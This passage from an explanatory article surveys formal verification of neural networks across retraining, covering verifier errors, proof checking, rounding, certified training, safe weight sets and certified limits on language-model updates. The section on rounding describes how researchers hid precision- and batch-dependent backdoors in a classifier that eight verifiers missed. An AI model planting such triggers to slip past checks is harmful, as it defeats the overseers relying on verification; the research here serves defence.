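Some of these difficulties have since eased. The 2026 version of α,β-CROWN supports both operations. That year's competition also introduced a new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. Ladner and colleagues explain that under the old format, each tool needed its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The designers of an aircraft-taxiing benchmark also needed a property that related their network's inputs to its outputs, and the old format's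 limits forced them to alter the network to pass its inputs through to its outputs. An AI coding agent could probably now also do much of the installation and conversion work.

Verifying a network therefore still takes expertise, but mostly of a different kind. Nobody has to write a loop invariant, but someone has to know before training which layers a verifier can handle. If the verifier later returns a useless bound, someone also has to work out whether the network, the property or the tool caused it. Bukhari and colleagues conclude, from a single project, that this takes expertise in both formal verification and neural networks, and few engineers have both.

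### When verifiers are wrong

A quick "proved" is of little use if the verifier is wrong. The 2025 competition scored every tool's answers twice, once counting a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly when the organisers ran it, and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The table gives the number of incorrect results on the main benchmarks, including counterexamples that a tool claimed but did not supply.

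| Verifier | Incorrect, exact check | Incorrect, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The organisers added the tolerance because they had found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, since differences in rounding slightly changed the network's output. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, and each one contradicted any proof a tool had reported for the same property. SobolBox, whose developer describes its proofs as unsound, lost 382 of them this way.

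Some of the additional errors are not real mistakes. The two-unit network never outputs more than 1, so the claim f(x) ≤ 1 is true. But with a tolerance of one millionth, any output above 0.999999 would count as a violation, and a correct proof would be marked incorrect. The 2026 rules therefore let a counterexample overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the property exactly in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on details of the arithmetic.

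The counts also leave out some mistakes, because the 2025 organisers could reject a proof only if some tool produced a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN's developers built a benchmark to expose more of them. Every property in it is false but the counterexamples are hard to find, so a tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug.

Software verifiers such as Verus have the same weakness, because they rely on the solver Z3, which has had dozens of soundness bugs. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write formally verified programs that check a solver's answers. These programs certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages written for the project, and a person reviewed only the specifications. Philipp also found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers, so checkers need scrutiny too.

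### Proofs that another program can check

A user can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier's answer of "proved" gives the user nothing to inspect on its own. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) therefore extended the verifier Marabou to record a proof as it runs. The proof is a tree of case splits, and each leaf holds evidence that its case contains no counterexample.

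In the two-unit network, where the units output a and b, a counterexample to the claim f(x) ≤ 1.5 would need a − b > 1.5. When both units are active, a = x and b = x − 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a − b = 1, which contradicts that requirement. The proof records which constraints to combine and what to multiply each by. The checker only does the arithmetic and confirms that the result is impossible, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. If a rounding error in the verifier has made a leaf of the proof invalid, the check fails and the user gets a warning, although the claim may still be true.

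The main drawback of proofs is their size, because every case needs its own evidence. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), recording proofs uses much more memory and requires switching off some of the verifier's optimisations. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues removed facts that the final proof did not need. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and checking 30% to 88% faster, but added 7% to 20% to the verification time.

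The checker must also be correct. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's original checker, a C++ program, can make rounding errors because it uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and includes a formal proof that the checking method is correct. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users choose between several modes because more reliable checking was usually slower. Competition entrants don't yet have to supply proofs, but Kaulen and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal.

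Another approach is to verify the tool itself, which is practical only if the tool is simple. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), Tobler and colleagues did this in Dafny. Their certifier doesn't split cases. It first computes a number L that limits how quickly the gap between the highest score and a rival score can shrink as the input changes. It then certifies that the answer stays the same within a distance ε if

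gap > L · ε.

If the gap is 2, L is 4 and ε is 0.3, then L · ε = 1.2 and the input passes. If ε is 0.6, then L · ε = 2.4 and the input fails, although the answer might be stable. The certifier computes L once for each version of the network and then runs only this short check on each input. The Dafny proofs that people have to maintain are about the certifier, which doesn't change when the network does.

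### The deployed network rounds its numbers

Rounding can make even a correct proof fail for the deployed network, because floating-point numbers keep only a limited number of digits and the order of the operations then affects the result. In the common 64-bit format,

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

The first sum loses the 1 because the format has too few digits to record a difference of 1 in so large a number. In the 32-bit format this happens at 2²⁴. A unit in a network may add up hundreds of terms, and the order in which they are added depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once.

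Szász and colleagues used this effect to hide backdoors in a digit classifier. They added units that detect the precision or order of addition and change the network's answers under a chosen condition. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another, run on a graphics card, was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten at a time.

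Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images for each altered network. All ten configurations missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the best-hidden one that depended on order. The latter adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it. The result is 512, but if the huge number comes first, the ones are lost to rounding and the result is 0. None of the eight environments they tried triggered this backdoor, though another might. Every verifier detected the easiest backdoor that depended on order. Four configurations detected one of medium difficulty, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck.

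These are deliberate attacks, and rounding is much less dangerous in ordinary networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates from Tobler and colleagues' certifier on three normally trained image classifiers. He found them only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances people normally use, his search found no certified test image with a nearby image that the network classified differently.

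The result changed when Murray altered a digit classifier's weights, adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But rounding errors became about a million times larger, and 24 of the 9,549 certificates were now demonstrably false, as were 370 certificates (7.9%) for a photo classifier altered in the same way. Rounding is therefore a smaller risk for a team that trains its own network than for one that downloads weights from a source it doesn't trust.

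### Covering the rounding

Murray's remedy is to include rounding in the check. An input passes only if

gap − L · ε − E > 0,

where E limits how much rounding can change the gap, both at the given input and at any input within the distance ε. If E is 0.1 in the example above, the left side is 2 − 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.7 and the input still passes. The table shows the share of test inputs that pass in 32-bit arithmetic. In the fourth column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and used the measurements to tighten E.

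| Network | Rounding ignored | Rounding covered | Covered, with measurements | Time to compute L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% | 5.5 s |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% | 10.3 s |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% | 18.4 s |
| Photos (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% | 19.5 s |

Accounting for rounding lowers the results only slightly, except on the photos. Murray attributes the larger drop there to the task, because the network for handwritten characters has the same architecture and its result drops by only about one percentage point. Attacks also show that at least a third of the photos are not robust, so no sound method could certify those.

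Speed matters because every retraining changes L. Tobler and colleagues calculated L with exact fractions, which took tens of hours for one layer of the photo classifier. Murray uses 64-bit arithmetic with a proven limit on its errors, and needs seconds. Each photo then takes 14 milliseconds with measurements, so rechecking all 10,000 after retraining would take less than three minutes on a laptop. Comparing this with the hundreds of machine hours estimated earlier isn't fair, since the networks and the measure of distance differ, and these networks were specially trained to keep L small. But the result shows that a new guarantee after retraining can be quick to compute if the team designs the network for it.

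Murray proved his theory in Rocq with extensive help from AI, and checked the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements himself. But the certifier that produced these results is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that nobody has formally verified. *TorchLean* (2026) narrows a similar gap by using a single Lean definition of the network, with explicit rounding rules, to run it, compute bounds and check certificates. Its fast arithmetic routines are still unverified.

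### Does new hardware require a new proof?

A proof about exact arithmetic ignores how machines round, so it doesn't cover the deployed network. When the hardware changes, the team doesn't need to redo the proof, but it does need a reason to believe that rounding errors on the new machine are too small to make the property fail.

A verifier can instead follow the exact order, precision and rounding of one deployment. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds computed this way are sound if the deployment always runs its operations in the same order. But the proof may no longer hold if a library update, a new graphics card or a different batch size changes that order, even if the weights stay the same. The team then has to run the verifier again, just as it would after retraining. Some software libraries keep the order fixed, but according to *TAO* (2025) they reduce performance and take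 considerable engineering work. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which some quantised networks use and whose rounding errors are easier to bound.

Murray's certificates don't have to be regenerated as often. They hold for every order of addition in a given number format, so they remain valid when the network moves between machines that follow the standard rounding rules. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers requires new certificates, and the method currently certifies nothing at 16 bits. The method also doesn't cover operations that a library has merged for speed, or the special arithmetic of some AI accelerators. A team that uses either would have to establish separately that the certificates apply.

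Some Dafny users found that moving to another machine can also break a proof, but the failure is visible and the program still works. A network may produce different outputs on the new machine while its old proof still passes.

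## Can retraining be limited so that the guarantee survives?

The methods so far check whatever weights retraining produces, but a team that controls the training can also influence those weights. Programmers sometimes change a design to make a proof easier, as the seL4 team did with many of its changes to the kernel's specifications, but they have to work out each change by hand. A team training a network can instead make provability part of what training optimises, or restrict training to a set of weights that it has already proved safe.

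### Training a network to be provable

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Certified training calculates at least part of this loss from provable bounds. The bounds usually come from the interval calculation in the first section, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as the core of all recent leading methods. If a layer's inputs lie in ranges with centres μ and radii r, its weighted sums lie in ranges with

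centre Wμ + B and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix of weights without their minus signs. Applying ReLU to both ends of each range gives the ranges for the next layer.

For a labelled image, this gives a lower bound on the correct answer's lead over each other answer that holds for every input in the permitted region. Putting these bounds into the usual loss formula gives the verified loss, which is at least as high as the loss on any input in the region. The verified loss is computed from the weights by simple arithmetic, so ordinary training can reduce it.

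Training the two-unit network to have a lower interval bound makes the claim easier to prove but can make the network less accurate. Let its output weights be a and −b, so that f(x) = a·ReLU(x) − b·ReLU(x − 1), and suppose training can change only a and b, which stay positive. For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic gives f(x) ≤ 2a. Lowering this bound to 1.5 requires reducing a from 1 to 0.75, and interval arithmetic then proves the claim f(x) ≤ 1.5 without any splits. But f(1) = a, so the output at x = 1 also falls to 0.75, even though the claim allows values up to 1.5. If the correct output there is 1, the network has become less accurate only because the bound is loose.

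To limit the damage, some methods minimise a mixture,

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (verified loss),

with κ between 0 and 1. Newer methods replace the ordinary loss with the loss on the worst input that an attack can find. This never exceeds the true worst case, while the verified loss never falls below it. Tighter bounds might seem an obvious improvement, but De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the loosest ones work best in training because they respond more smoothly to changes in the weights.

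De Palma trained one network only against attacks, then used certified training on a second while also pushing its internal features toward those of the first. The table compares the two. The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image, and the last column covers only the first 500 test images.

| Images and permitted change per colour value | Training | Correct on unaltered images | Withstood attacks | Proved robust |
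|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | attacks only | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| | certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | attacks only | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| | certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | attacks only | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| | certified | 28.2% | 17.9% | 5.6% |

On CIFAR-10 with the larger changes, the first network withstood attacks on 41.6% of images, but the verifier could not prove it robust on any of the 500 it tried. Certified training raised the proved share to 35.8%, close to the share that withstood attacks, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 23 percentage points. With the smaller changes, ordinary accuracy fell by less than 7 points. The method is much easier to justify when a team needs protection only against small changes.

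Progress on the larger changes has been slow. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned old and new methods equally carefully and found that the older ones were still competitive on these changes. They also found that published results overstate performance, because researchers commonly choose training settings using the same images they report results on.

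Certified training doesn't remove the need to verify each new network. It reduces the average loss over the training images, so some of them can still have poor bounds, and it guarantees nothing about new images. SABR, a leading method, calculates bounds for only part of the permitted region during training, so its loss isn't a true upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The checks can still take a long time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify a selection of the best networks from one method and 1,585 hours for those from another. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced this to 208 and 227 hours and led to the same conclusions about which networks were best. They recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to prove a few more images robust. This approach would suit a team that retrains often.

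### Keeping the weights in a safe set

A safe weight set allows a team to do the expensive proof once, before retraining. In the two-unit network, f consists of straight pieces that meet at x = 1, so its largest value for x between 0 and 2 must occur at 0, 1 or 2. The values there are 0, a and 2a − b. The claim f(x) ≤ 1.5 therefore holds exactly when

a ≤ 1.5 and 2a − b ≤ 1.5.

These conditions describe every safe choice of the two output weights. After retraining those weights, the team can check two inequalities instead of running a verifier.

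The update from an earlier section, a = 1.3 and b = 0.7, breaks the second condition. The team can project it onto the safe set, which means replacing it with the nearest safe pair, a = 1.14 and b = 0.78. Then 2a − b = 2.28 − 0.78 = 1.5, so the claim holds. With this replacement, retraining raises a by 0.14 instead of the intended 0.3, and lowers b by 0.22 instead of the intended 0.3.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to larger networks. They define a "locally invariant domain" as a connected set of weight settings that includes the current one and in which every setting meets a specification. The largest such set would be ideal, but finding it is intractable for a real network, so they restrict the search to simple shapes.

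The simplest shape is a box, which gives each weight its own interval. In the two-unit network, one safe box has a between 0.875 and 1.125, and b between 0.75 and 1.25. Its worst corner, a = 1.125 and b = 0.75, gives 2a − b = 1.5. Projecting onto a box is easy, because any weight outside its interval moves to the nearer end. Projection changes the update above to a = 1.125 and b = 0.75. It works with any new data and any training algorithm, because it depends only on the weights training produces.

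Boxes also exclude many safe updates. For example, a = 1.4 and b = 1.5 satisfy both conditions, but the box would reduce them to 1.125 and 1.25. A zonotope, which is roughly a box with slanted sides, could allow a to rise further as long as b rises with it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose both shapes but work out the calculation only for boxes.

Their algorithm enlarges the box and applies a penalty whenever a bound on the network's error exceeds the limit. The bound is again calculated with intervals, but now the weights vary and the input is a fixed example. At x = 2, the box above gives values of f between 2 × 0.875 − 1.25 = 0.5 and 2 × 1.125 − 0.75 = 1.5. The interval calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. Once the search stops, a final calculation certifies the lowest accuracy that any weights in the box could have on the examples.

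### An average is not a guarantee for every input

The guarantee from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues covers only average performance, estimated from sampled data, whereas the conditions for the two-unit network cover every input. In their experiments, the specification is a minimum accuracy on an earlier task.

Because the examples are only a sample, the team has to leave a margin. To guarantee a true error rate of at most δ with confidence 1 − β, it needs

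worst error on the sample ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where N is the number of examples and "worst" means a bound that holds for all weights in the set. For a limit of 10% and 99% confidence, 1,000 examples require a margin of 4.8 percentage points, so the bound must be no more than 5.2%. With 10,000 examples the margin shrinks to 1.5 points. The examples must be random draws that played no part in choosing the set.

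Even with a correct certificate, the errors could be concentrated on one rare but important kind of input. An ACAS Xu property must hold for every input in a region, so proving it would require intervals for the inputs as well as the weights. Plain intervals are too loose for this even in the original two-unit network, so the verifier would also have to split the input region and prove the property on each piece for the whole box of weights.

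### Does a safe set leave any room to learn?

A set containing only the current weights is safe, but it makes retraining pointless. A larger set might be almost as useless if it is too narrow in the directions in which retraining needs to move the weights.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues encountered this problem with a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time. When they made the box as large as possible, accuracy on the second pair of digits was only 0.20. The search kept widening the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights needed for new digits stayed nearly fixed. The most useful boxes appeared early in the search, before the largest ones, so the team saves several boxes along the way and chooses among them during retraining.

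A small sample of the next task's data helped much more. The algorithm used it to estimate which weights the new task would need, then froze 82.5% of the weights and concentrated on giving the others room to change. Average accuracy on the second pair rose to 0.73, compared with 0.39 for the best choice of frozen weights without such data. Results varied considerably over the 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 even for the best settings with advance data. A team can realistically collect such data if it already knows why it is retraining, but not if it has to promise safety before it knows what will change.

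Depth is a harder problem, because interval bounds become looser with every layer, and intervals on the early weights loosen them most. The algorithm therefore gives early weights very narrow intervals, and in a deep network they can end up effectively frozen. For photographs, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues kept most of the network fixed and retrained only its final part. In another experiment, they used frozen language models to turn text into lists of numbers, and retrained only a single layer that used those numbers to classify the text as hateful or not. In that experiment, safe sets gave useful guarantees for the original dataset, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new one. But retraining only the last layer can't teach the network to detect new features.

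The objection is therefore partly right, but a safe set can block learning either because its shape is too crude or because the new data conflict with the specification. In the two-unit network, the box excludes a = 1.4 and b = 1.5 only because of its shape, and a better-shaped set would allow them. If the new data required f(2) = 1.9, however, no shape would help, because that output violates the specification. The team would then have to give up either the new behaviour or the old specification. The improvement from 0.20 to 0.73 suggests that, at least in small networks, much of the lost room for retraining comes from poorly chosen sets rather than a real conflict.

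### Repairing a network after training

Provable repair begins with a network that has already failed a check. An engineer states what the output should be for certain inputs, and an algorithm looks for the smallest change to the weights that satisfies all the requirements.

This is easiest in the last layer. For a fixed input, the values entering that layer are fixed, so each requirement is a linear condition on its weights. At x = 2, for example, the condition is 2a − b ≤ 1.5. Standard optimisation methods can handle large numbers of such conditions. For the faulty weights a = 1.3 and b = 0.7, the smallest repair is again a = 1.14 and b = 0.78, because finding it is the same problem as computing the projection.

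The algorithm can repair a whole region by dividing it into pieces on which the network is linear and imposing the requirement at the corners of every piece. Here the corners are x = 0, 1 and 2, which give exactly the two conditions for the safe set. Changing the first layer could move the corners, but changing the last layer doesn't, so the repaired network satisfies the claim throughout the region. As in branch and bound, the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

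A repair can change outputs that were already acceptable. In this example, f(1) falls from 1.3 to 1.14, although 1.3 was acceptable. A repair can also be impossible within the chosen layer. Here f(0) is 0 whatever a and b are, so no change to them could make it 0.5. The next round of retraining may undo the repair unless the team keeps the repair's conditions as limits on the weights.

### Limiting updates to large language models

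A large language model is far too big for these methods to cover all its weights usefully. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) instead proposes a statistical guarantee about the model's decisions. Before training, the developer describes in a file which inputs the update is meant to affect, such as medical questions, and publishes a fingerprint of the file so that this "declared change envelope" can't be altered later to fit the result. After training, the developer runs the old and new models on the same prompts and counts how often their decisions differ outside the envelope. This rate, called leakage, can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

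A certificate can require few test prompts. If the true leakage were 2%, the chance of seeing no changed decision in 149 random prompts would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%. So seeing no change in 149 prompts rules out leakage of 2% or more with 95% confidence. Usama and Qadir's test requires 172 because it also allows for a few changes and lets the developer check the results continuously.

Ordinary updates fell far short of passing. Usama and Qadir fine-tuned two models using LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights. One update trained on medical questions, another on legal questions, and a third on a policy of filing technology news under business. They then added an anchoring term to the loss, which penalises departures from the old model's answers on unlabelled prompts. The table gives the leakage on multiple-choice questions.

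| Update | Qwen 7B, plain | Qwen 7B, anchored | Llama 8B, plain | Llama 8B, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

None of the plain updates received even a 5% certificate. With a suitable anchoring strength, all six updates received one after 200 to 1,750 prompts outside the envelope. Anchoring preserved the large policy change, but on Qwen it reduced a 2.8-point gain on medical questions to between 1.5 and 2.2 points.

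The certified limits add up over successive updates. If a decision outside every envelope differs between the first model and the last, at least one update changed it, so the total drift is no more than the sum of the individual leaks. After four anchored updates, the drift was 4.3% on Qwen and 5.8% on Llama, within the certified limits of 12.0% and 17.6%. After four plain updates, it was 19.0% and 41.1%. But the limit grows with every update. At 5% per update, it reaches 100% after 20 updates, or less than three weeks of nightly retraining. Comparing the latest model directly with the first gave tighter limits of 5.2% and 6.8%.

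As with safe weight sets, a low average can hide frequent failures on one kind of question. One anchored update that taught the models false facts leaked only 5.3% on Qwen and 7.3% on Llama, but it changed about 90% of the answers to questions about related facts. The method does not yet work for open-ended chat. Processing the prompts in different batches was alone enough to change the substance of 11% to 21% of an unmodified model's responses, and no update received a certificate.

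*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes limiting changes to the weights instead of changes to the decisions. The method lets a company prove to an auditor that an update stayed within a declared limit, without revealing the weights. The limit can apply to the overall size of the change (its norm), the number of weights changed, or the rank of the change, which is low for LoRA updates. To check the size, the method adds up all the weight changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this many times, and proves that every total is small. A large change would probably produce at least one large total.

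They tested a prototype, which simulates part of the cryptography, on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The proof took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check, and was 1.7 megabytes in size. In separate tests, the method rejected all 500 updates that exceeded their declared rank and 498 of 500 that were 50% over their size limit.

Shang and colleagues state that these proofs constrain how the weights change but not how the model behaves. A rank limit alone guarantees little about behaviour. In the two-unit network, every change to the output weights has rank 1, including the one that broke the claim. A size limit can guarantee more if someone has already proved that all weights within it are safe. The limit of about 0.22 calculated earlier for the output weights meets this condition, so proving that only these weights changed, and by no more than that,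 would also prove the claim. For GPT-2, the size limit was 3.0 on the blocks it applied to, and Shang and colleagues don't show that every model within that distance behaves acceptably.

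## Can anyone say precisely what a learned component should do?

All the guarantees so far depend on a specification that somebody has already written. Practitioners find specifications hard to write for ordinary software too, but a programmer at least knows what rule the program should follow. A team usually trains a network because nobody could write the rule down. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) argues that specifying a task by hand in terms of a network's inputs is no easier than programming a solution to it.

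A pedestrian detector has the same problem as the cat classifier in the first section. Its contract would be that if a picture shows a pedestrian, the network reports one. The precondition needs a formula that recognises a pedestrian from the pixel values, and anyone who had that formula could use it instead of the network. Specifications of learned components are therefore usually partial, covering only some inputs or constraining the output in only some respects.

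The argument doesn't apply to every network. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, replaced an existing lookup table. Some databases use a network to predict where an item is stored because the prediction is fast, even though the correct position of every item is known. In such cases a team can check the network against a rule it already has.

### A controller, an image classifier and a language model

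ACAS Xu is fairly easy to specify because its five inputs have physical meaning, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation by giving a range for each. The standard benchmark has ten properties. Ladner and colleagues explain that four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. These properties leave most of the behaviour unspecified. For example, none of them fixes exactly where the advice should change from weak left to strong left.

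A single pixel has no such meaning, so properties of image networks tend to be weaker. The 2026 competition included an object detector that proposes 845 boxes for each picture. The property to be verified is that, after small changes to the pixels, at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. A detector could satisfy this and still report several objects that aren't there.

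For a language model, even the postcondition is hard to state. Nobody has a formula that decides whether an answer is harmful, and the same answer may be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. The competition's sentence-classifier benchmark tests a much narrower property. Its designers took sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and varied each one by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They then converted every version into a list of 30 numbers. The specification requires the classifier to give the same answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains those lists.

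The box is defined precisely but corresponds only loosely to meaning, because it may contain points that match no sentence or match a sentence with a different meaning. The designers suggest using verified classifiers to filter the input to larger systems, but a proof about the filter does not guarantee anything about what the language model writes once a question gets through.

### What researchers prove instead

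Local robustness avoids defining a pedestrian by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled and considering only pictures close to it, instead of every picture of a pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical definition, so the most common approach is to approximate them by small regions around the training examples.

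These regions cover very little. Geng and colleagues measure the distance between two images by the largest change to any pixel. In one of their examples, changes of at most 0.2 per pixel make the network classify a handwritten 1 as an 8. Any region around that image in which the answer provably stays the same must therefore be smaller than 0.2. A new picture of a 1 can easily be further away if the digit is in a slightly different place. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the regions around the training images covered none of the test images.

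A network can also be perfectly robust but useless, for example if it gives the same answer to every picture. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), which presents faster ways to prove robustness, warns that the formal property differs from what people ordinarily mean by "robustness", and that a proof could make people complacent.

Some researchers use a second network to describe more realistic changes. In one competition benchmark, a generator takes a picture of a digit and produces slanted versions of it, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier reads all of them correctly. This covers changes that would be hard to write as limits on single pixels. But the generator is part of the specification, so the proof covers only the slanted digits the generator can produce.

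#### Activation patterns

Geng and colleagues proposed a different substitute, a specification taken from inside the trained network. It is an activation pattern, which lists some units that must be active and some that must be inactive. In the two-unit network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the pattern "first unit active, second unit inactive" covers inputs greater than 0 and at most 1. In a larger network, a pattern can cover a big, irregular region that nobody could describe in terms of pixels.

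The pattern for the digit 1 comes from running the training images of a 1 through the network and recording which units were active. With a threshold of 99%, the pattern includes every unit that was active on at least 99% of those images and every unit that was inactive on at least 99% of them. A lower threshold adds units, so fewer images match the whole pattern. The counts in the table are totals for all ten digits.

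| Threshold | Test images (of 10,000) that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

They then used the verifier Marabou to prove that the network assigns the same digit to every input that matches a suitable pattern. A single pattern covered up to 84% of the test images for its digit, compared with 0% for local robustness.

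The proof shows that the network is consistent, not that it is correct. One test image that people had labelled 7 matched the verified pattern for 1. The image may well have been ambiguous, but the pattern can't show which label is right, because it is drawn from the network's own units and describes what the network classifies as a 1.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, a 2024 follow-up by Geng, Wang and colleagues, calls the underlying difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem. People use machine learning because they can't write a precise definition of the task, but they need one to verify the result. The paper proposes learning the specification too. Its method removes units from a pattern as long as the proof still succeeds, so that the pattern covers more inputs.

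The team tried this on the region where ACAS Xu's advice is "weak left" in one head-on encounter. Small neighbourhoods around three points covered 4.23% of the region. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, and removing unnecessary units raised this to 32.43%. About two-thirds of the region remained outside the specification, even though the network has only five inputs. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, the team could estimate patterns but not verify them.

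#### Comparing two runs

Some properties compare two runs of a network, so nobody has to know the right answer for either. Monotonicity is one of these. If a larger input should never lead to a smaller output, the property is

x ≤ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. An engineer who doesn't know the correct number of hours may still know that certain changes in the sensor readings should never raise the estimate. The benchmark tests this for shifts of 5% to 20% from given readings. A network that always predicts the same lifetime would pass both this test and a robustness test.

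After retraining, a team can also compare the new network with the old one. Suppose retraining changes the second unit's bias in the two-unit network from −1 to −1.2. For x between 0 and 2, the two versions' outputs never differ by more than 0.2. Since the old output never exceeded 1, the new output can't exceed 1.2, and the claim f(x) ≤ 1.5 still holds. A specification that limits the difference between versions needs no definition of correct behaviour, but it preserves the old network's mistakes. If the team retrained the network to change its behaviour, it still has to state where the two versions may differ.

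#### Statistical guarantees

A statistical guarantee replaces the formula with people's judgement of a sample. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in all of 3,000 randomly chosen pictures that contain one. The calculation used for leakage in the previous section then lets the team claim with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 0.1% of pedestrians.

This guarantee is closer to what the team wanted to know than local robustness is, because it concerns real pictures of pedestrians. The team can also reuse the labelled pictures after retraining, as long as nobody has used them to train the network or to choose between versions. But a car that passes 1,000 pedestrians a day could still miss one every day. The guarantee also applies only to pictures from the same source as the sample, so if the sample came from summer streets, the guarantee doesn't cover snow.

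### From the world to the network's inputs

Even an engineer who knows exactly what to require has to state it in terms of the list of numbers the network takes as input, which the surrounding program has usually rescaled. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between statements about the world and statements about these numbers the embedding gap.

Suppose a program converts a distance of d metres into the input

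x = (d − 20,000) / 60,000.

Once the distance is rescaled, a requirement for intruders more than 50,000 metres away becomes a requirement for x > 0.5. If an engineer writes only "x > 0.5" in the specification, a reader has to find the two scaling constants elsewhere to know what it means. For a yes-or-no input, a program may use 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", but specifications commonly allow every value in between, because listing the two values separately creates more cases for the verifier. The verifier can then report a counterexample at 0.97, which no real input would produce.

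Network verifiers read specifications in the VNN-LIB format. A robustness property that fits on one line of mathematics could take a couple of thousand lines in the first version of the format. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) set out the theory behind the second version, which the 2026 competition introduced. Besides the formal grammar mentioned earlier, this version has rules for number types and a precise definition of when an input satisfies a query. They also formalised the standard in the proof assistant Agda to make sure its parts are consistent with one another.

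The new version lets a specification refer to hidden units, which activation patterns require, and to several networks at once. A team can declare that two networks are the same, as monotonicity properties require, or that they have the same structure but different weights, which suits comparing a network before and after retraining. The verifier may then reuse results from one network when analysing the other. All 24 benchmarks in the main part of the 2026 competition used the new format, though some tools fell back on the old one for constructs they didn't recognise.

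VNN-LIB 2.0 doesn't define what the network computes. The network is in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format, which has no formal definition. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the ONNX documentation described convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence without a mathematical definition. A working group formed in 2024 to define part of ONNX, but by 2026 it had announced no release date. Roy and colleagues work around this by listing what any network format must define and building VNN-LIB on that list.

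The format also lets an author declare a network's numbers as "real". The verifier can then ignore rounding, so its result may be false for the deployed network, but the specification now records that the author accepted this risk.

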